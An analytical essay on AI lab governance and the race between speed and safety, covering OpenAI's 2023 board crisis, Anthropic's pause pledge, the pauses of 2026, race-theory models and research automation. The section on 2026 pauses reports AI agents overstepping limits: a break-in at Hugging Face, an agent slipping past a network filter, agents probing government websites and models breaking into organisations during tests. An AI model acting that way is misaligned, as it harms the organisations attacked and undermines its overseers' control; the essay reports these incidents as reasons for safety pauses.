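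Three witnesses are too few to show why 700 people signed. They also testified long after the event, and few people would tell a court that they had signed for the money. Still, two of them had accused Altman of dishonesty and the third worked on safety, so people evidently could sign without having much confidence in him.

The employees' reasoning makes sense once most colleagues have signed. If 600 of 770 employees have promised to leave, an employee who agrees with the board must choose between a working company with Altman and a nearly empty one without him. Keeping the old OpenAI under a more honest chief executive is no longer possible. If the employee also expects those 600 to carry on the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them, signing can look like the safer option.

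Fear that the company would collapse is the best-documented motive, and it is compatible with the financial motive because a collapse would have made the shares worthless. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board probably led many employees to sign. Their threat to leave together was credible because Microsoft's chief technology officer had publicly promised to match their pay, so they didn't risk unemployment.

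### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians may do too much as well as too little. The usual criticism is that they will do too little, because founders, investors and staff with shares all push them towards profit. They may also do too much, because investors can't replace them and nobody can tie their pay to success when a benefit to humanity can't be measured the way profit can. Guardians may therefore harm investors and set back their own mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

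They draw a comparison with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to a separate board, most of whose directors would choose their own successors. These directors were to protect the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever controlled operations and finances. The two sides settled their disputes in private for about twenty years.

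In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the brand would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because they believed sales there were inconsistent with its social mission. Customers boycotted Unilever, several American states sold its securities, and the directors and Unilever ended up in court. The directors' decision ultimately made the sales they opposed more secure, because in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls.

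Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025. The new owner then limited directors to nine years of service, which removed the chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The ousted directors have challenged the changes in court.

| | Ben & Jerry's | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardians' power | Social mission and brand only | Full control of the company |
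| What they did | Ended a licence | Dismissed the chief executive |
| Who defeated them | The owner, through its control of the business | Staff and investors, by threatening to leave or withdraw support |
| Time until defeat | About a year | Five days |
| Effect on investors | Boycotts, lawsuits and a lower share price | A few days of severe risk |
| Effect on the mission, as guardians saw it | Clearly the opposite of what they wanted | Disputed |

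In both cases, the guardians had the right to decide but depended on people who could make the decision useless. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors who answered to people with money at risk. They are probably right, though such directors might also have tolerated a chief executive they couldn't trust for as long as he made money.

The comparison is weaker on the harm to investors. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. Some of that fall was unrelated to the announcement, since investors also sold Unilever's shares in January 2022 after it bid £50 billion for a drug company's consumer-health business. OpenAI's investors came close to losing everything, but three months later staff sold shares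 at nearly three times the valuation of a year earlier.

Success is also much easier to judge at Ben & Jerry's than at OpenAI. Anyone can check whether Ben & Jerry's ice cream is on sale in Israel. OpenAI's directors wanted a chief executive they could believe and, through him, a safer company, and outsiders have no simple way to check whether they got either.

Fried and Reiter found guardians of this kind at only three firms, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they acknowledge that this is very few to generalise from. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked tolerably for two decades. According to a disclosure in the paper, one of the disputes is linked to a private arbitration for which Fried was an expert witness. Fried and Reiter don't claim to know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI. They argue more narrowly that anyone designing such a body should worry about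 rash action as well as timidity, and the two crises support this.

### Did the dismissal make OpenAI less safe?

Fried told Gioino that safety at OpenAI seems to have suffered overall. Altman is still there, the directors who cared about safety are gone, and leading researchers who shared their concerns have left. In their paper, Fried and Reiter wrote more cautiously that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe".

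Campbell testified that she was concerned that OpenAI's new directors lacked the safety experience of those they had replaced. In late 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence. About half the team left rather than take other jobs at the company. She thought OpenAI would find it hard to achieve its mission without such work, although she said xAI's approach to safety was probably worse.

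It is harder to show that the dismissal caused these losses. Sutskever left six months later and Murati ten, and both had other reasons to start their own companies. Murati is also an odd example of a departing safety advocate, because she had led much of OpenAI's technical and product work. The Superalignment team would have had difficulty getting computing power under any board, since ChatGPT's success had made every chip more valuable. The old board might not have stayed intact anyway, because Altman and Sutskever had already discussed removing Toner.

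OpenAI also gained some safeguards later. Its board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and in 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured the committee's power to block releases. The crisis may have helped by drawing attention to the nonprofit's role, though OpenAI's attempt to restructure would have involved the attorneys general anyway. Some of the people OpenAI lost went on to do similar work at other labs.

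The failed dismissal probably weakened the advocates of caution inside OpenAI for at least a year. There is much less evidence that it made the company's models more dangerous.

A bad result also doesn't prove that dismissing Altman was wrong. Suppose the directors had put the chance of a serious accident at 10% if they kept him, 6% if a more candid successor took over, and 13% if they dismissed him and he came back. By those estimates, dismissing him would have reduced the expected risk if the dismissal had more than a 43% chance of lasting (3 ÷ 7). They could have improved those odds by checking Murati's claims, securing senior staff's support and preparing a public explanation beforehand.

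One reading of the failure is that OpenAI's guardians were inexperienced and that better ones might have won. Fried and Reiter argue instead that nobody can remove bad guardians who choose their own successors, so a structure that works only with good ones is unsafe in the long run. Fried expects OpenAI's present directors to do nothing drastic and says that Altman chose them. That overstates Altman's control over the first replacements, since D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, was one of the three directors who took over in 2023. But Fried's expectation is still plausible, because directors who have joined since then know that the attempt to remove Altman failed.

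### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will test and safeguard its models as they become more capable. It used to include a promise to stop developing a model that might be dangerous until adequate safeguards were in place. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that weakened this promise. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite, the company would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

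Suppose Anthropic is training a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards will take three more months. The old policy would require Anthropic to stop training for those three months, but the new one lets it continue if OpenAI already sells an equally capable model.

The case for the change is reasonable. If people can already get dangerous help from OpenAI's model, a pause at Anthropic protects few of them and lets a lab that may be less careful gain ground. But a pledge to pause matters most when competition is close, and that is when the new policy releases Anthropic from it. Amodei himself says the leading American labs are rarely far apart, so the exception could apply much of the time.

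Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed that procedure, its directors voted for the weaker pledge and its trustees had a chance to object. The trustees could only advise, and it is unclear what advice they gave. Directors they had appointed did not become a majority of the board until April.

Fried and Reiter treat the change as an effect of competition, which fits the usual worry that guardians do too little. But the trustees may have agreed with the managers. Outsiders can't tell whether a guardian gave in or was persuaded unless someone publishes the discussion. The dispute with the Pentagon came to a head in the same month, but it doesn't explain the change well because it was about how the military could use existing models.

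### The restriction of Claude Mythos

Six weeks later, in April, Anthropic held back a model that it could have sold widely. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers, but gave access only to selected partners. NPR reports that the decision to limit access followed internal tests. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking, biology and chemistry, but kept the original Mythos restricted.

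Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told NPR that the trust and the founders were aligned, and that this helped them delay the release. He gave no example of what the trustees did. If the trustees and founders agreed, the founders would probably have restricted the model anyway, so the case provides little evidence about whether the trust can stop a release that the founders want.

Gadinis added that Anthropic felt it was ahead of its competitors at the time. A company with the best model loses fewer customers by waiting, because they have no better model to switch to. Anthropic took in more money in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year, so the restriction can't have hurt it badly. It may have lacked the computing power to serve a large new model anyway, in which case it gave up even less by waiting. That would resemble the delay at Northfield, the invented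 lab, where late chips were one of two causes.

The restriction still meant that Anthropic kept a model of Mythos's class from most of its customers for about two months while competitors worked to catch up. It had a specific safety reason that outsiders could understand, since a hacker with the same access could have attacked software that billions of people use. The test results explain the decision better than any known pressure from staff, investors or trustees.

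### The pauses and delays of 2026

Most of the decisions to hold back later that year followed accidents. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. (In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding it for good results.) It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it wrote in *Path to Astra* the following month.

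In September OpenAI paused training again, this time more broadly. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent in a training run that had slipped past a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI suspended other training and evaluation of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

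Within days, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks.

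| Decision | What the lab gave up | Best-supported explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, and a later start for its largest run | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic's pause, announced in August | Several weeks of higher-risk training | Break-ins during its own tests |
| OpenAI's September pause | Most work with its strongest models, for an open-ended period | Agents that got past controls |
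| The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Poor results in internal tests |
| Anthropic's November delay | At least six weeks before pretraining a new model | Unfinished safeguards, by Amodei's account |

Neither company has given a cost for any of these decisions. Engineers can often use the chips for other work during a training pause, so a pause costs less than its length suggests. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the most expensive step, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model. But releasing a model that ignores its limits could have lost OpenAI customers and led to lawsuits, so a board that cared only about profit might have made the same choice.

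OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had the power to require the two pauses and the shelving, but it is unclear whether it ordered them, approved them or only heard about them. The committee may also have influenced the outcome without a vote, if managers withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because they expected the committee to block it. Without minutes or a witness, outsiders can't tell whether that happened or whether managers reacted to alarming test results on their own.

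The accidents explain these decisions better than staff pressure does. The July petition called for government action and didn't request any of these pauses. Some employees did influence the decisions by investigating the failures and telling managers how serious they were. Government pressure may have made it harder for the labs to continue, especially once agents had probed official websites, but the labs had strong reasons to stop before any regulator told them to.

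Anthropic's delay of 30 November is different because Amodei didn't tie it to a particular accident. He said only that the company needed better safeguards, and that it could wait longer than six weeks if it wasn't satisfied with its progress. The Business Times attributes the decision to the company and mentions neither the board nor the trust. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but it is also unclear whether the committee played any part in the delay.

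The announcement came six days after Axios reported that many employees doubted the safety of unreleased models. The timing is consistent with pressure from staff, but no document or witness connects the two. Competition had also become less of an obstacle because OpenAI had recently delayed its work, and a lab loses far less by waiting when its rivals wait too.

Amodei also had a political reason to accept a delay. Democrats had just swept the midterm elections, making safety legislation more likely. On the same day, he asked Congress to let the government halt models too powerful to contain, and to make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using its latest models to train new ones. A chief executive who has just accepted a delay can ask for such rules more convincingly. Hours later, Altman and Brockman published an essay calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative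 to people.

The November delay went further than the February policy apparently required. Anthropic's own policy allowed it to continue whenever a rival was level with it, but Amodei chose to wait in a race he described as close. That counts in his favour, but the delay depended on his and his colleagues' judgment, and they could decide differently next time. As a listed company, Anthropic will have to tell shareholders each year how often its board met, but not how the directors voted on a model.

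## How a larger prize changes the choice between speed and safety

Anthropic was worth well over a trillion dollars when Amodei delayed its next model in November 2026. If the prize (the value of being first, or among the first, with much more capable AI) grew tenfold, he and everyone around him could become less patient. But they may also have more to lose, because a disaster can destroy the prize.

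### A model of one delay

The following model is an original illustration, and its numbers are invented. Someone with a say over a release chooses a delay of d weeks to maximise

U = (1 − p)qV − pL − cd

- p is the chance of a disaster.
- q is the chance that the lab wins the race.
- V is the prize, as far as this person benefits from it.
- L is the harm they would bear in a disaster beyond losing the prize.
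- c is what each week of delay costs them directly.

Let p = 0.2e^(−d/10), so the risk is 20% if the lab releases the model at once and about 7% after ten weeks of safety work. Let q fall at a rate r of 1% a week as rivals catch up.

Suppose first that L and c are zero. One more week of work lowers p by about p/10, which raises the chance of avoiding a disaster by a proportion p/(10(1 − p)). The same week lowers the chance of winning by a proportion r. The best delay makes the two equal:

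p/(10(1 − p)) = r

With r at 0.01, this gives p = 1/11, or about 9.1%. The risk falls to that level after 10 × ln(2.2) weeks, or about 7.9 weeks. V cancels out because it multiplies both what the person gains from another week and what they lose. Someone competing for $1 billion and someone competing for $1 trillion would therefore both wait about 7.9 weeks.

The prize matters again once L or c is above zero. The risk at the best moment to release is then

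p = 10(r + c/qV) / (1 + L/qV + 10r)

where qV is the expected prize at that moment.

| L as a share of qV | c as a share of qV | r per week | Risk at release | Best delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 9.1% | 7.9 weeks |
| 100% | 0 | 1% | 4.8% | 14.4 weeks |
| 10% | 0 | 1% | 8.3% | 8.8 weeks |
| 0 | 0.5% | 1% | 13.6% | 3.8 weeks |
| 0 | 0.05% | 1% | 9.5% | 7.4 weeks |
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 16.7% | 1.8 weeks |

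Someone who gives the harm from a disaster the same weight as the expected prize waits 14.4 weeks. If the expected prize grows tenfold and the harm stays the same, they wait 8.8 weeks. A larger prize makes someone whose main concern is the weekly bill wait longer. They wait 3.8 weeks when the bill is 0.5% of the expected prize, and 7.4 weeks when the prize is ten times as large. As the prize keeps growing, both waits approach 7.9 weeks.

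For someone with both concerns, a larger prize shortens the delay if L is greater than 110 weeks of the delay cost c, and lengthens it if L is smaller.

A larger prize could reduce caution more if it intensifies the race by attracting more rivals or making existing ones spend more, because a lab that waits would then lose ground faster. When r doubles to 2%, the best delay drops from 7.9 weeks to 1.8, and at 2.5% or more it is zero. Doubling r changes the delay more than either of the tenfold increases in the prize just described.

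### How realistic are the numbers?

Nobody has measured r. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developer stopped. If r is 1% a week, a lab that waited a year would lose about 41% of its chance of winning, which seems plausible for a lab that far ahead. Amodei thinks the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so r may well be higher for them.

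Another paper by Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models a race between three labs. His numbers imply that when the labs are level, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 5%, or a little over 1% a week. But he chose those numbers to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so they offer little independent support.

The assumption that ten weeks of safety work cut the risk by almost two-thirds looks optimistic. Gan assumes that a cut of that size takes a year. If he is right and r is still 1%, the best delay for someone with no L or c falls from 7.9 weeks to zero, because the lab loses its lead faster than it reduces the risk. V still cancels out of the calculation.

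### What each group stands to gain and lose

For employees who hold shares, V is mostly the value of those shares, and c includes the cost of waiting to sell them. An employee who would pay 10% a year to have the money sooner loses about 0.19% of its value with each week of delay. With no other costs, their best delay is 6.1 weeks instead of 7.9.

The model so far assumes that a disaster wipes out the prize. An employee who sells their shares before anything goes wrong keeps the money, so they maximise qV − pL − cd. If L and c are zero, they have no financial reason to wait. If L equals the expected prize, they wait 6.9 weeks, but if the prize then grows tenfold, they don't wait. A larger prize is therefore most dangerous when people can cash it in early. Long vesting periods and lock-ups reduce this problem by keeping employees exposed to what happens later.

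The diversified pension fund described earlier owned $15 billion of Anthropic and would lose $70 billion on its other shares in a disaster. If its Anthropic stake represents its expected prize, L is about 4.7 times qV and the best delay is about 24 weeks. Its stakes in Anthropic's rivals would lengthen the best delay. An investor with nearly all their money in one lab has a much smaller L and would behave more like an employee.

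**Founders.** A founder's V may include influence over how the world uses AI, as well as a stake worth billions. Founders who fear disaster can still want to hurry, for a reason that Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls a saviour premium. Suppose a founder believes that their own lab has a 95% chance of building advanced AI safely, but that the nearest rival has only an 85% chance. In the founder's view, letting the rival go first would add ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, so the worse they think a catastrophe would be, the more urgently they want to win.

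Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. At most one of them can be right that his lab is the safest of the three, but if each acts on that belief, all three go faster than any of them would like.

If trustees have no financial stake and care only about preventing harm, V and c are zero for them and every extra week is an improvement, so they would never release the model. But the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to serve humanity, which also gains from new medicines and cheaper goods. For trustees who count those benefits, V is positive and could be enormous. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that the value of winning could even exceed the loss from human extinction, depending on what one expects to happen otherwise.

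How long trustees wait also depends on whether they think people would benefit just as much from a rival's AI. Suppose that L equals the expected benefit and each week of waiting loses 0.05% of that benefit. Trustees who think only their own lab would use the technology well wait about 14 weeks. Those who think any leading lab would use it well wait about 44 weeks, because they believe humanity loses nothing if their lab falls behind, which makes r zero. Trustees who share the founders' confidence in their lab will therefore restrain it much less, even though they own no shares.

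### Does the size of the prize matter in published models?

The best-known model of an AI race leaves out the size of the prize. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams that each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. Success is always worth 1 to the winner and disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so a larger prize would not change how much safety the teams choose, as in the illustration when L and c are zero.

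The important factor is instead enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose five teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and capabilities range from 0 to 2. The chance of disaster is then 60% at an enmity of 1 and 20% at an enmity of 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about teams' capabilities can increase the risk. With two such teams at full enmity, the risk is zero when nobody knows any team's capability and about 42% when everybody knows both. The teams take the biggest risks when they know that their capabilities are nearly equal.

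Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, varies the prize while holding the loss from a catastrophe fixed. Each developer chooses how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions improve its chance of winning, but a catastrophe occurs if the least restricted version crosses an unknown threshold. In his numerical example, two developers who value winning a tenth as much as they fear catastrophe accept a 6.7% risk of one. If the prize doubles, his formula gives a risk of 12%. Even an unlimited prize raises the risk only to 60%, because a catastrophe would destroy the prize as well. The illustration has the same kind of ceiling when fear of disaster is what holds people back.

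In Polborn's model, only the most reckless developer's prize affects how labs choose between speed and safety. A more careful rival that kept its restrictions would lose its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it copies the reckless one. A lab owned entirely by diversified pension funds might therefore be no more careful than a competitor whose owner wants to win almost regardless of the risk.

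Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, separate the size of profits from how much a firm gains by moving ahead. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a steady pace. If either firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Multiplying all profits by ten doesn't change the firms' choices, but making profits rise more steeply with a firm's own capability encourages racing.

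One of their examples can be adapted to show this. Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, and the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's. In the model's units, the firms race if the danger is below 0.5 and can't keep racing if it is above 1. Between those cutoffs they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other, so at a danger of 0.9 they could still pace themselves. If a larger prize raises the growth rate from 2 to 3, the cutoffs rise to 1 and 1.5, and lasting restraint is no longer possible at a danger of 0.9.

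In Gan's model, too, the total value of the industry cancels out, but the share that goes to the winner matters. In his main case, the labs put half their computing power into capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. That figure comes from an AI Futures Project scenario and isn't a finding. The risk falls to 49% if the winner's prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and rises to 81% if it makes up three-quarters.

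These results suggest that a growing AI industry needn't become more reckless if its profits are spread among several labs. Customers who can easily switch to a later model help spread profits by reducing the reward for being first. A windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to share extraordinary profits, would also reduce that reward. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such a promise using the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

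### Does a shared disaster hold anyone back?

In the illustration, the loss from a disaster, L, always makes people wait longer. Tan argues that a shared disaster doesn't have this effect once a rival is about to deploy. He models two countries and assumes that a failure by either would harm both equally. A country that holds back gives up the prize but still faces the same risk, so the harm doesn't affect its decision.

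Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm to each side. If the winner takes everything, a country acting alone should deploy only if the prize is above about $122 billion. In a race, it deploys if the prize is above about $11 billion. Doubling the harm raises the first threshold to about $233 billion but doesn't change the second. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, because countries in it deploy even though they expect doing so to leave them worse off.

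His result depends heavily on assuming that the rival will go ahead whatever happens. When Fudenberg and Koh let each firm respond to what the other has done, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, as Tan summarises it, both sides can also hold back if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead two countries to accept a moratorium. The models therefore differ more over timing than over the effect of fear. Fear can support an agreement while both sides are still able to wait, but it does little to restrain a lab that expects its rival to release next week.

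It also matters who is harmed when something goes wrong. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety go faster but risk a setback that harms only them. That fits a lawsuit or a leak of customers' data better than a loss of control over AI. A lab can avoid a private loss by being careful, so the loss does not cancel out in the way Tan describes. He therefore proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment, though no court could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

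### More labs, and one lab that slows down

The models differ on whether adding competitors makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues mostly find that it does, although the effect can reverse when each team knows only its own capability. Polborn finds that two competitors are the worst case, as long as winning matters less to them than avoiding catastrophe, because a small cut in safety is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors. In his example, the risk falls from 6.7% with two developers to 4.5% with five.

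A year later he reached a different result with two co-authors in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which assumes that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. Beyond a certain number, firms race even though each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI. The first result concerns how many restrictions developers remove, and the second concerns how they divide scarce resources. Labs make both choices, so these models can't settle whether a merger between two labs would make AI safer.

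Researchers also differ on how much a single cautious lab can achieve. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and reports that competitors should slow down if one firm credibly commits to doing so. Gan finds a much smaller benefit. In his model of three labs, if one almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction there would be if all three followed the same rule.

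When one lab slows down modestly, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. In Gan's model with three evenly matched labs, the other two slow down slightly if the winner's prize is more than three times what each lab would keep regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is less. A larger prize makes each lab race harder, but it can also make labs a little more willing to slow down when a rival does.

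Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes want to go second so they can learn from a rival's experiments. A lab that waits may discover which safeguards fail without having an accident itself. For such a lab, r could be close to zero or even negative, but only if someone else goes first.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms can hide their internal models for long enough, one that breaks a shared slowdown can build a large lead before its rival reacts. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could therefore help labs slow down together, if rivals learn what the evaluators find.

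Most of this is theory, but some evidence comes from people playing a simplified race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponents' latest moves. The stakes were far lower than at a frontier lab, but the finding suggests that the labs in second and third place need watching at least as closely as the leader.

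### What the models leave out

These models treat each lab or country as a single decision-maker. In a real lab, an employee might prefer a delay of 6 weeks, a trustee 14 and a pension fund 24. The models can't predict whose preference prevails, which may change as some of the three become harder to replace.

The models also treat safety as separate from a lab's ordinary business. Gan leaves out what customers pay during the race, so a lab in his model can't lose customers by delaying or win them by being safer.

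Perhaps the most important omission from most of these models is disagreement about how risky development is. In the illustration, someone who puts the starting risk at 10% rather than 20% waits about one week instead of 7.9, a bigger change than either of the table's tenfold increases in the prize produces. People who stand to make a fortune may find it easier to believe the lower figure, so a larger prize could shorten delays by changing their beliefs, even where V cancels out of the calculation.

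Testing can shift those beliefs in the other direction. The illustration assumes that risk falls smoothly while a lab works on safety, but a lab may discover that its model is worse than it thought. If tests showed that the starting risk was 40%, the best delay would be 14.8 weeks. A lab that commits to a release date before testing gives up the chance to act on such a result.

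## How automated research and larger sums shift leverage

OpenAI's staff were able to force their board to take Sam Altman back in November 2023 because the company was worth very little without them. Research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, could reduce that leverage. If a lab's models can do most of a team's work, managers have much less to fear from the team leaving. Belfield found that staff activism has relied on demand for scarce talent, and automation would weaken that demand too.

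Automated research would also weaken the leverage of employees who want faster development. If OpenAI's models could have replaced the roughly 700 employees who threatened to quit in 2023, the board could have kept Altman out.

### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents a prototype measure, the R&D Automation Index, which grades research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human does. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work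 was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. A person still chooses and supervises each task Claude leads, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without 26% of its researchers.

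OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that for every eight hours OpenAI's research staff worked, their AI agents now worked a total of 3.1 eight-hour days. That total adds up agents running in parallel, so it doesn't mean that each agent did a researcher's job. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* says that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents rarely did high-level planning.

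Both companies measured themselves. The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the nonprofit spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, also with wide uncertainty.

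The philosopher Toby Ord disputes how much the test scores show. He points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when Ord allows for this jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. METR relied more on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders can't tell whether it resolves his objection.

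In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model reported far larger gains, saying they worked about 12 times as fast as they would without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company.

The two numbers can be consistent, though. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but neither worked on the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, explains how in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from both better software and more computing power for training, and that computing power did not grow any faster than before. For overall progress to double, software must therefore improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If that matters as much as their labour,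 labour has to increase by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which brings her very rough estimate to ten times.

Gains of that size could make researchers more or less valuable. When a researcher resigns, the lab loses ten times as much work as it used to if AI needs that particular person to direct it, but it may lose very little if any colleague can direct the same agents. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them, which suggests that individual researchers are more valuable for now, but METR also saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

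### What a 20% walkout would cost

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers who expect to finish a new model in 30 weeks. Two hundred of them threaten to leave unless managers add six weeks of safety testing. In this example, all the researchers do equal amounts of work, and the lab's pace depends only on how much work gets done.

| Share of the lost work that AI can do | Pace after the walkout | Time to finish | Delay |
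| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 37.5 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
| Half | 90% | 33.3 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| Nearly all (95%) | 99% | 30.3 weeks | About 2 days |

A manager who cares only about speed would accept six weeks of testing to avoid a 7.5-week delay, but not to avoid a 3.3-week one. The researchers' threat stops working once AI can do more than a sixth of the lost work. If AI can do 95% of that work, the researchers could win a delay of only about two days.

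If a larger prize makes every week of delay cost ten times as much, the six weeks of testing also cost ten times as much, so the manager makes the same choice and the threat to leave still wouldn't work. But a larger prize also lets the lab offer people more money to stay. If six weeks of delay cost $2 billion, a 7.5-week delay costs $2.5 billion, and the lab could offer each of the 200 up to $12.5 million. With a prize ten times as large, it could offer each up to $125 million. People who are leaving over safety might refuse, but if half of them accepted, the delay would fall to 3.3 weeks even without help from AI.

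The table may overstate what staff could achieve even without automation. If computing power for experiments matters as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, losing a fifth of the researchers slows the work by only about 11%. The model would then be 3.5 weeks late instead of 7.5.

OpenAI's figures imply that if a fifth of its researchers left, the others could keep the same number of agents busy by each running 3.9 agent-days per working day instead of 3.1, which looks manageable. The lab would have more trouble replacing the departing researchers' judgment about what to try and when an agent has gone wrong. People still have to correct agents often, so a lab in late 2026 probably falls somewhere between the table's first two rows, but no lab has published a test of this.

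### Why the remaining experts may matter more

A walkout's effect also depends on who leaves. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic also said that human review of code had become its new bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the total time.

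If a project takes 90 weeks of coding and experiments followed by 10 weeks of human review, losing half of the reviewers doubles the review to 20 weeks but makes the whole project only 10% longer, at 110 weeks instead of 100. If AI cuts the coding and experiments to one week, the same reviewers can almost double the project's length by leaving, from 11 weeks to 21.

Employees who review code have leverage only as long as the lab requires human review. Managers could train AI to do the reviewing, or skip it. Resignations by the most careful reviewers could backfire, because managers under pressure might then run code that nobody has read.

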